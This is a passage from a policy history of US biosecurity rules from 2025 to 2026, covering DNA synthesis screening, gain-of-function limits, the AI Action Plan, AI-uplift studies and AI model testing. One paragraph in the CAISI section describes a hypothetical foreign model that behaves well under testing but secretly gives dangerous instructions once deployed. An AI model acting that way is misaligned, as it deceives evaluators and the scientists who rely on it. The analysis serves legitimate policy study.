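Trump also asked for "a commonsense approach" and a review at least every four years. OSTP had planned to review its 2024 framework every two years.

The official reason for screening changed more than the requirement did. In 2024 OSTP had said that the framework "helps manage the risks of AI" so that the country could enjoy AI's benefits in biology. Trump's clause refers only to minimizing "the risk of misuse", and his order opens with research that might endanger Americans if left unrestricted. The White House fact sheet went further in treating screening as a laboratory problem, calling both 2024 policies "inadequate policies that rely on self-reporting" and saying that they failed to protect Americans from "dangerous research practices". But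 screening is meant to stop buyers with bad intentions, who may not be researchers.

The complaint about self-reporting applied more to the screening framework than to the pathogen policy, which had several layers of review. But Trump's order did not solve the problem. Biden had also asked for "verifiable" screening, and the result was a signed form. The new order left out the NIST standards and DHS tests that might have given an auditor something to check. The penalties in section 7 apply to holders of federal grants and contracts, and many DNA companies have neither. Under the order as written, a university that bought from a careless supplier could lose its funding, but the supplier would face no penalty beyond losing a customer.

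The gain-of-function dispute explains why this order existed and why its penalties were so prominent. It explains less about the screening clause, whose wording came from an AI policy. Neither the April story about the draft nor Britschgi's later account identifies who added the clause. But the dispute clearly provided a new place for it, in an order the president's supporters wanted, after the order that first contained it had been revoked.

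### The officials behind it

In April, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Gerald Parker had led the drafting and had shut out federal agencies, chiefly NIH's infectious-disease institute. It gave no source for the claim that he had shut them out. Parker, a veterinarian, had commanded the Army's main infectious-disease laboratory and worked for three federal departments. CBS News reported in *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* that he had served under presidents of both parties and had recently headed the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board. Ashish Jha, Biden's former COVID-19 coordinator and a frequent critic of Trump's appointments, called Parker "a very good choice".

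In July 2024, Parker testified about the 2024 pathogen policy, calling it "a significant step forward in the right direction" and praising its wider definitions. But he said that departments still judged the research they paid for, that the policy barely covered private funding, and that it was unclear what would happen if a scientist failed to flag a risky project. He asked how agencies would "verify that their trust is well placed" in "a system built on trust." Only three projects had gone to HHS for special review between 2017 and 2019, which suggested to him that the earlier system had trouble identifying the projects that needed it.

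The order closely matches several of his criticisms. He wanted scientists' own responsibility combined with "prudent top-down oversight", and section 4(a) calls for "top-down independent oversight". He said Congress would have to authorize oversight of private research, and section 5 calls for a legislative proposal. He asked how departments would audit their agencies and grantees, and section 4(a) includes audits.

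Parker was more cautious than the White House about the origin of COVID-19. He told senators that the virus "may have emerged" from a laboratory incident, while the White House wrote in its fact sheet that a laboratory accident or similar incident "likely caused" the pandemic. Parker said the country needed better oversight whatever the virus's origin, but he wanted to leave most life-science research alone. His testimony offers a case for much of the order that does not depend on the lab-leak theory.

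Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, made the public case for the order at the signing. He and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had both asserted that gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the pandemic virus, Britschgi reports. Bhattacharya rejected the usual defense of the experiments, that they protect against pandemics, and said they might cause one by accident, according to The Hill's *Trump signs orders on gain of function research, drug manufacturing*. He also said the new rules would make the research "go away forever", the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. By August he was speaking of making "a calculation", on a podcast with an aide who called the research "sometimes really important".

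Critics of the order within the gain-of-function debate worried about who would carry it out. Parker resigned that summer after about six months, without formally becoming head of the pandemic office, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*. He cited personal reasons. NIH's lead official on the new pathogen policy, Lyric Jorgenson, had led the drafting of Biden's policy. Jeffery Taubenberger, the acting head of NIH's infectious-disease institute, had long performed and defended gain-of-function research. OSTP recruited Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence official who had said in 2023 that regulators should weigh the risks of both over-regulating and not regulating.

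### Reactions

Republicans mostly treated the order as a response to COVID-19. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Applauds President Trump’s Executive Order Banning Dangerous, Taxpayer-Funded Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) tied it to the House's two-year investigation of the pandemic. In February, Robert Redfield, who ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Trump's first term, had urged Trump to act in a commentary written with a Heritage Foundation scholar. *President Trump Should Reinstate President Obama’s Moratorium on Risky Biological Research* (Redfield and Moffit, 2025) presented halting the research as a return to a Democratic president's policy.

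Biosecurity groups were more interested in the screening clause. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological weapons, welcomed the clause in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, but wanted incentives for suppliers that complied, so that American firms would not lose business. NTI's main concern was that the order defined gain-of-function research so loosely that the pause could "grind large areas of life science research to a halt", including pandemic defense work.

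Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that works mainly on AI policy, sent OSTP detailed advice in July. Weathers (2025), in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, praised the order as one that "puts America First" and agreed that self-attestation had left dangerous gaps. He proposed that accredited private assessors audit suppliers and place test orders for dangerous sequences to see whether suppliers caught them. He also wanted a protected system that could compare orders across the industry, to stop buyers from splitting an order among companies. He asked Congress to put the purchasing rule into law, because one based on executive orders could change with each administration.

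In his advice to OSTP, Weathers also brought back the AI argument for screening, which Trump's order had replaced with a different one. He warned that AI could help people design sequences that matched nothing in a supplier's database, and recommended federal prizes and partnerships for software that could recognize a dangerous function in an unfamiliar sequence. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) submitted a narrower comment, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), on ways to assess screening and the need to keep updating the standards.

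Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefense programs at George Mason University, called the new policy "quite problematic" and "incredibly disruptive" (George Mason University, *Gregory Koblentz*, 2025). NOTUS's *Trump Signed an Executive Order Limiting Infectious Disease Research* reported that many scientists expected the order to discourage research that helps the country fight disease. The penalties are large enough that a laboratory unsure whether the order covers its project has a strong reason to drop the project.

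The order divided opponents of gain-of-function research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and one of the best-known critics of the research, called it a "major step". Others were disappointed that the order suspended the research in the United States instead of banning it.

### What applied while the replacements were late

NIH acted on pathogen research within two days of the order. On 7 May, its *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that it would not accept new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH also withdrew its January notice (NIH, 2025) telling grantees how to follow the 2024 policy. Britschgi dates the suspension of that policy to January, but NIH's notice remained in effect until May. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of 9 May, no other agency had told its grantees what to do.

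Universities had spent a year preparing to review research under the 2024 policy, but now they had to apply a pause instead. Harvard Medical School told its researchers that the order superseded the 2024 policy and that work meeting the new definition had to stop. Trump had not said whether the older dual-use and P3CO rules, which the 2024 policy was meant to replace, still governed other research.

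On 18 June NIH said that it would also suspend existing projects. It gave grantees until 30 June to search their own research and report anything that met the definition, including collaborations that NIH supported but did not fund, as quoted in the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*. Six weeks earlier, the White House had criticized previous policies for relying on self-reporting. NIH was now relying on it too, and nobody had clarified the definition that scientists had to apply.

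In July NIH announced it was suspending funding for 40 projects. Even opponents of gain-of-function research criticized the list, according to Britschgi. It included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost nothing on viruses. Ebright said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on it, and accused NIH's virology staff of deliberately leaving them out. He may be right, but a vague definition and a short deadline could also have produced such a list.

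OSTP missed the 3 August 2025 deadline for the screening framework and the 2 September deadline for the pathogen policy, and did not explain the delay. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor before NIH let him go in August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason to be late. The arguments he had heard were about how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds. Britschgi also suggests that senior officials were distracted by the administration's AI policy, which OSTP was writing at the same time. The Daily Caller News Foundation pointed to staff turnover, including Parker's departure. A government shutdown slowed the work that autumn, but it began about a month after the second deadline.

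OSTP released the research policy on 28 July 2026, 329 days late. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says that projects identified in 2025 as potentially dangerous remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements under the new policy.

The status of the DNA screening rules was less clear. Trump had ordered OSTP to replace the 2024 framework but had not suspended it. Its requirement for grantees had been due to start on 26 April 2025, nine days before he signed, but the Biden order that created the requirement was no longer in force. Trump also told agencies to enforce an "updated Framework", which did not exist yet. ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, kept the old requirements on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under a note saying that agencies would revise or replace them. A supplier could reasonably keep following the 2024 text, but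 would have had trouble finding out how seriously any agency meant to enforce it.

The dates in that text did not change either, so the wider definition of a "sequence of concern" was still due to take effect on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) warned in the legal publication Law360 that companies would have to start flagging sequences for what they do, as well as for resembling something on a government list. Ram describes this as an obligation, although OSTP had asked only for efforts. The guidance meant to make the change workable had not appeared, so a company that wanted to comply still had no official explanation of what would be enough.

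OSTP issued the screening policy on 5 November 2026, 23 days after the wider definition was due to begin. Trump had allowed 90 days for the rewrite, but it took 549.

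## Biosecurity in the 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, eleven weeks after President Trump signed his order on pathogen research, his administration again cited AI as a reason to screen DNA orders, this time in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommends policies for achieving what the White House calls "global AI dominance". Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. The last page of recommendations is headed "Invest in Biosecurity".

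### What the plan recommends

The AI Action Plan's biosecurity page says that AI could do good in biology, such as finding cures for new diseases, but could also create "new pathways for malicious actors" to make harmful pathogens. The plan proposes three measures in response.

The 2025 AI Action Plan would require every institution that receives federal money for scientific research to use only DNA suppliers and synthesis machines with "robust" screening of sequences and customers. It also called for a way to enforce this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", meaning the signed statements that suppliers gave under the 2024 screening framework. Biden's order had applied to agencies that fund life-science research. The plan's wording is broader and, read literally, would cover a university whose only federal grants were in physics.

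Under the next measure, OSTP would bring government and industry together to find a way for suppliers to share data with each other to spot "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers".

The last measure was for the government to build and maintain "national security-related AI evaluations", or tests of what AI models can do. The sentence does not mention biology, and it also appears word for word on the previous page, which covers frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and lists biological weapons among several dangers. There, officials gave the leading role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that would test frontier models "in partnership with" their developers.

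None of the plan's biosecurity measures was binding. The biosecurity page sets no deadlines and does not define "robust" screening or specify who would check it. Officials already had a way to issue the DNA rule, because Trump had told OSTP to rewrite the 2024 framework. The rewrite was due by 3 August, eleven days after the plan came out, but OSTP missed the deadline.

### Where each measure came from

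*Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, which Melissa Hopkins wrote for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, traces the DNA rule back through Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous pathogen research to Biden's 2023 order on AI. In the 21 months between Biden's order and the Action Plan, officials kept the basic requirement but changed their explanation for it with each document.

The enforcement language is more closely tied to the gain-of-function dispute. Hopkins notes that it mirrors the May order, which had heavy penalties and which the White House promoted by criticizing self-reporting. But people who worked mainly on AI, including Weathers, had reached the same view of attestation. The May order probably made enforcement easier for the administration to adopt, though it was not the only source of the idea.

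The plan's instruction to test AI models came from earlier AI policy rather than the May order, which did not mention such testing. According to Hopkins, Biden had included a similar instruction in a national security memorandum on AI. The Trump administration had also described this kind of work when it announced CAISI, a renamed version of the AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration had set up.

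Data sharing, the newest of the three, addresses a weakness that Hopkins says the 2024 framework did not fully solve. A buyer can order fragments of a dangerous sequence from different companies. Suppliers' records might expose such a purchase later, but suppliers could not detect it as it happened.

Hopkins proposed that NIST choose an outside body to run a shared database. Suppliers would report suspicious orders to it but could not look through it, which would protect customers' privacy and keep companies from seeing their competitors' business. She thought Congress would probably have to fund it. Her design goes further than the text of the plan, which mentions suspicious customers but not sequence fragments. A list of customers rejected by other companies would also fit the text, but it would not catch a buyer with a clean record who split an order among suppliers.

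Biosecurity groups had asked for much of this. When the White House invited public comments on the plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked it to "preserve and reaffirm" the 2024 framework. The center also wanted the AI Safety Institute or its equivalent to develop ways to test models for biosecurity risks, with the aim of setting standards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) made a stronger screening framework its first request, according to its announcement of the response. NTI's *Public Comment Response to RFI* also urged the United States to promote screening abroad, partly so that American DNA companies would not have to compete with foreign ones that skipped it. Officials wrote in the plan that working with allies on international adoption would be "essential."

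Hopkins was pleased that the plan included the DNA rule and the biological testing of models, which she counts among her center's main requests. The overlap doesn't prove that the comments influenced officials, who could have copied the DNA screening rule from the president's May order. The comments are a better explanation for the return of the AI argument, which the order lacked and which these groups had been making to the White House that spring. But officials writing a plan about AI also had an obvious reason to describe screening as an answer to AI.

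The biosecurity page does not mention gain-of-function research, laboratory accidents or COVID-19. Its stated concern, as in Biden's order, is people who intend harm.

### A new rule in a plan to remove rules

The plan opens with a section called "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and another section encourages open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. The plan also calls for compulsory DNA screening, but that rule would apply to universities and DNA suppliers, and AI companies would have no new duties. They would work with CAISI as partners, and officials did not revive Biden's requirement that companies report on their most powerful models.

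The biosecurity page is in the part of the plan on diplomacy and security. That part also recommends stricter export controls on AI chips and argues that America "must impose strong export controls on sensitive technologies". By placing biology there, officials treated it as a matter of keeping dangerous things from enemies. They were willing to use government power for that purpose, although they treated most rules on AI companies as obstacles.

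This division leaves a gap, because a check on DNA orders cannot do everything a check on a model might. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that screening against lists will probably fail to catch AI-generated agents over time. It calls for screening software that itself uses AI.

The administration also wanted AI developers to have more biological data. Hopkins lists a proposal to consider sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land so that scientists could train biological models on them. She supports better data but wants the government to leave out organisms that could cause a pandemic, or at least restrict access to their data. She cites GISAID, an international database of flu viruses, as a scientific resource that already checks who its users are. She worries more about future automated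 laboratories, which might produce thousands of results on how viruses spread or escape immunity. Someone could train a model on those results without handling the viruses.

Such experiments were familiar from the gain-of-function dispute, where the danger was the altered virus and any published instructions for making it. In Hopkins's view, the data could also be dangerous, because a model might learn general rules from them and apply those rules to other viruses.

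### How much AI helps someone make a weapon

The case for the biosecurity page depends partly on how much AI helps a would-be attacker. The best-known warning in July 2025 came from OpenAI, which applied its "High" rating for biological risk to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it adopted the rating as a precaution and turned on the associated safeguards. The rating therefore shows only that OpenAI could no longer confidently rule out the danger.

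A laboratory experiment that summer tested this more directly. Hong and colleagues, who reported the results in February 2026, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to have access to either AI chatbots and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic material. The main measure was how many people in each group completed the central sequence of tasks.

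Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person means very little. By a rough standard calculation, these results are consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate effect on the small number who might succeed.

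People with AI did better, however, on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they suggest that AI may have helped people with parts of the work without helping them complete all of it.

Tacit knowledge is a common explanation for why the chatbots did not help more. It consists of skills that people learn by practice and have trouble putting into words, such as judging whether cells look healthy. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the chatbots and found that the chatbots' frequent wrong advice was also a barrier.

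This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because developers are trying to fix wrong advice. A more accurate model could remove some of the errors that held people back in 2025, though it is unknown how many more of them would then have succeeded. If beginners had failed only because they lacked practice, a better chatbot might make little difference, at least until it could watch them work and correct them.

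The trial also has limits unrelated to the quality of the chatbots. It tested beginners, and AI might be more useful to someone who already has some training and knows which advice to distrust. It covered laboratory work but not the other steps in an attack, such as choosing, acquiring or spreading a pathogen. On the other hand, participants had a working laboratory and no reason to hide their work, so a real attacker would probably have a harder time.

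According to Hopkins, chatbots mostly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some biological models could also make the worst possible outcome worse. King and colleagues trained AI models on millions of natural genomes and used them to design complete bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked when tested. Homeland Security News Wire reports that a mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural one, which might one day be useful in medicine.

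The study by King's team shows that AI can design a whole working virus. The viruses it designed were bacteriophages, which do not infect people, and viruses that do are often more complicated. The team was also expert and had a laboratory in which to test its designs, so the study does not show what a beginner could do. Two biosecurity researchers, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, responded in *Science* that people can now write viral genomes with AI but lack the governance needed to steer that ability safely.

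By mid-2026 some former officials had become more confident that chatbots were dangerous too. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former policymakers, judged in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) that language models "can now provide meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". This expert opinion followed a public meeting and does not measure how many more people would succeed with a model's help.

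The one large randomized trial found no clear uplift, which shows that a chatbot can answer biology questions well without clearly helping a beginner do the experiments. But the models it tested are more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, so the trial does not prove that current chatbots are harmless. The case for DNA screening can still hold despite this uncertainty, because biosecurity experts were recommending it long before chatbots existed.

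### What CAISI can test

CAISI was supposed to provide better evidence, but its authority is limited. Hopkins says it manages voluntary agreements under which it tests models for national security risks, so a company can decline to take part. The plan's recommendations on frontier models also do not require the results to be published.

Companies have made some of this work public. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that CAISI and its British counterpart had tested the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological and other weapons. The two agencies found weaknesses, which Anthropic then fixed. The tests did not measure how much the models could help a novice if the filters failed.

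Hopkins urged CAISI to concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic. Leading companies already run dozens of expensive biological tests, and she thought CAISI would run short of money and spend too much effort on lesser dangers if it copied them. She proposed that CAISI start with the outcomes that matter most, identify the abilities a model would need to cause them, and then design tests for those abilities.

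She also thought CAISI should test a very small number of biological models as well as chatbots. Her example is Evo 2, which was released in February 2025 and took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is less than a fortieth of the general threshold at which Biden's executive order required companies to report a model, but more than twenty times the order's threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Since Trump revoked the order, no comparable federal rule has identified such models, so CAISI would have to find them itself and offer to test them. CSIS made a similar proposal. It wanted CAISI to include tools with no commercial developer and suggested using TRAINS, an existing task force of federal agencies that test AI for security risks.

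Officials also asked CAISI to look for hidden malicious behavior in foreign AI systems. Hopkins imagines a model that behaves well during testing but, once in use, secretly gives a scientist instructions for something more dangerous than the scientist requested. Her scenario is speculative, though it draws on research in which language models deceived the people training them. Tests that only involve asking a model dangerous questions and grading its answers would miss this behavior.

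Meanwhile the White House had lost many of the people who might have acted on CAISI's findings. About 30 specialists worked on biosecurity there at the end of Biden's term, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report. Under Trump, at times nobody worked on it full-time. By August 2026 the small team included two CIA employees, an Air Force physician, a part-time employee of RAND and a junior fellow without access to classified information. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats, but the White House had few specialists of its own who could question what a company told it.

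### Trump's proposal at the United Nations

On 23 September 2025, two months after the plan came out, Trump combined the argument about pathogen experiments with enthusiasm for AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He said that "reckless experiments overseas gave us a devastating global pandemic" and that many countries were still doing extremely risky research into biological weapons and "manmade pathogens", according to CNN's transcript (2025). He then announced that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using a new "AI verification system that everyone can trust".

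The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing biological weapons. It covers nearly every country but has no inspection system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Negotiators spent years on a verification proposal until the United States refused to support it in 2001 (Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). An American president's call for verification was therefore a surprise.

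Transcripts differ on how closely Trump tied the experiments to the AI proposal. In CNN's transcript, the phrase "to prevent potential disasters" ends his warning about dangerous research. In the PBS transcript, quoted in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the phrase begins his announcement of the AI system, which makes the system a direct response to the research. The two sentences are adjacent in both transcripts, so the connection is clear in either.

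The connection is weaker as an argument. Trump was describing a research accident, while the convention prohibits work on weapons and permits peaceful research. If COVID-19 did come from a laboratory accident, the accident alone would not have broken the convention. AI also does not remove one of the difficulties of verification. Fluegel explains that the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, so an inspector may be unable to tell which its users intend. He writes that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible, and that no expert on the convention expects AI to solve the problem alone.

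The Trench is a disarmament blog whose author has attended meetings on the treaty for 29 years. He concluded from Trump's delivery of the speech that the main points came from a prepared text, while the remarks about nuclear weapons and the promise of AI were improvised. He also reports an unconfirmed rumor in Geneva that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, pressed for the passage containing the proposal late in the drafting. Kennedy had blamed gain-of-function research for the pandemic, so the rumor, if true, would directly link the dispute over that research to American policy on AI and biological weapons.

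Russia called the idea "brilliant", Fluegel reports. Trump's remark about reckless experiments may have irritated China, with which he was trying to negotiate a trade deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Addresses UN General Assembly* says the remark probably undercut his efforts elsewhere in the speech to avoid offending Beijing.

The White House published no plan in the next two months, and by 4 December Fluegel could find no further action. He still thought diplomats should treat the speech as a sign of political interest and offer Trump projects that would also spread American AI abroad, such as tools to help poorer countries prepare their reports under the treaty.

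American officials finally explained their position on 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as its first question. According to The Trench, the main speaker, State Department under secretary for arms control Thomas DiNanno, described the pandemic as a probable consequence of risky biological research. He then said AI could support the treaty by helping countries fill out forms, flagging worrying research, detecting outbreaks and improving the screening of DNA orders. He turned to verification in his last paragraph, calling for "new thinking" without mentioning AI.

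DiNanno combined the laboratory-leak theory, AI and DNA screening in a single official argument. He did not describe a verification system, and the United States submitted no working paper on one. Russia praised the idea but blocked the agenda of the treaty meeting that had opened the same day, and the meeting did not proceed.

In 2026, countries continued negotiating how to strengthen the treaty. At the August session, they made progress on a process for reviewing new science but remained divided over controls on sharing biological materials and technology. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), they had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations, including any on verification, for a conference in 2027.

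At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump rejected international regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme" (The Standard, *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*). This was consistent with his 2025 proposal to use AI to enforce limits on biology, since he had never suggested then that other countries should help set limits on AI.

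## Republican resistance to AI regulation and the exception for biology

By 2025 Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the states were writing their own. Many Republicans wanted to stop them through preemption, a federal measure that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. That spring, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, his two main technology advisers, supported it. The moratorium was the top priority for big technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

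### The Senate rejects a moratorium

In the Senate, Republicans tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also objected, but she agreed to a five-year version that exempted some state laws with Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. She then backed out and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

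The amendment passed 99–1 on 1 July 2025. The margin overstates Republican opposition to preemption, because even Cruz voted for the amendment once the deal had failed.

Neither sponsor based her argument on biological weapons. Blackburn said the moratorium "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles as examples.

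The moratorium would still have mattered for biology, because it would probably have blocked any state law that made developers check whether their models could help someone build a weapon. State rules on buying DNA, like California's guidance for its universities, would probably have survived because they do not regulate AI.

Three weeks after the vote, Kratsios and Sacks signed the AI Action Plan, which called for mandatory DNA screening at federally funded institutions. They supported this stricter rule for biology within a month of supporting fewer rules for AI companies.

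### Trump's order against state laws

Republicans tried again later that year through the annual defense bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he wrote that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump used lawsuits and funding conditions. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" laws and make the states that had them ineligible for part of their federal broadband funding. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants. These conditions were meant to discourage states from regulating AI, while in biology the federal government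 was using funding conditions to make universities buy screened DNA.

He also asked Kratsios and Sacks to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. Trump allowed exemptions for "other topics" but did not mention biology, so a state law about AI and biological weapons had no special protection. California had passed one that September, requiring the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

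The White House released its proposal on 20 March 2026. The four-page document made 27 recommendations and relied on existing agencies for oversight, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports that officials asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", but to let states keep enforcing laws that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers. By mid-November 2026 Congress had enacted no law giving the government broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

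### The June 2026 order

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order that would have given the government early access to the most capable AI models. He said he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Twelve days later he signed a slightly different version.

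The main change shortened the government's access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump settled on 30 days.

The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about hacking. Under it, the National Security Agency runs a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and designates the model a "covered frontier model" if it scores high enough. The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

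The order does not mention biology, pathogens or DNA. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, however dangerous its advice might be. In *Five Things*, the biosecurity newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026) called the omission of biology conspicuous.

One likely reason is that the danger from hacking was easier to demonstrate. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), describes models that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anyone can check whether attack software works, but it is much harder to establish whether a chatbot helps a beginner make a virus, and the one large laboratory trial had found no clear effect. The White House also had very few biosecurity specialists who could have argued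 for including biology.

### The September accord and the task force

The next agreement with AI companies, which was voluntary, did mention biology. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models for problems in "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team would check those controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and a committee of independent board members would oversee the work. The signers also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops.

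The accord created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company that failed its audit would not be breaking the law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump used similar language approvingly, telling reporters, "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (CNN, 2026, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*).

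Sixteen months earlier, the White House had condemned Biden's biology policies because they "rely on self-reporting". The accord is only partly at odds with that criticism, since it includes outside audits, which the 2024 DNA screening framework lacked. But the accord has no penalties, while under the 2025 order, universities could lose federal funding for up to five years.

In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter around the time of its first meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Members agreed to address biosecurity, cybersecurity and control of AI models, and to ask the president's science advisers for a report on the risks. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission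 Report On Technology's Risks*.

The charter may go further, as it reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, and must also cover the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the effort lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

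On 5 November, the day the White House issued its DNA screening policy, the Justice Department announced a task force. Its duties include advising on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

A week later, on 12 November, Trump's task force made its first notable recommendation, to ease legal liability after cyberattacks. Accounts differ on whom this would help. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defenses an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes an attempt to get AI companies to report serious incidents, with limits on liability for 12 months and possibly longer. The official summary in Channel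 NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* also covers cyberattacks and the reporting of safety incidents. Biosecurity was on the task force's agenda in October, but the task force had produced no biological measure by 12 November.

### Bills to regulate the models

A few Republicans in Congress did want binding rules for AI developers. In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas joined Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King in proposing federal oversight of the most powerful models. The proposal covered only the risks of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. That December, with Democrat Maggie Hassan, they introduced a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill would have required developers to guard against those risks and submit their models for review before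 release. That Congress ended about two weeks later without acting on the bill, and Romney retired.

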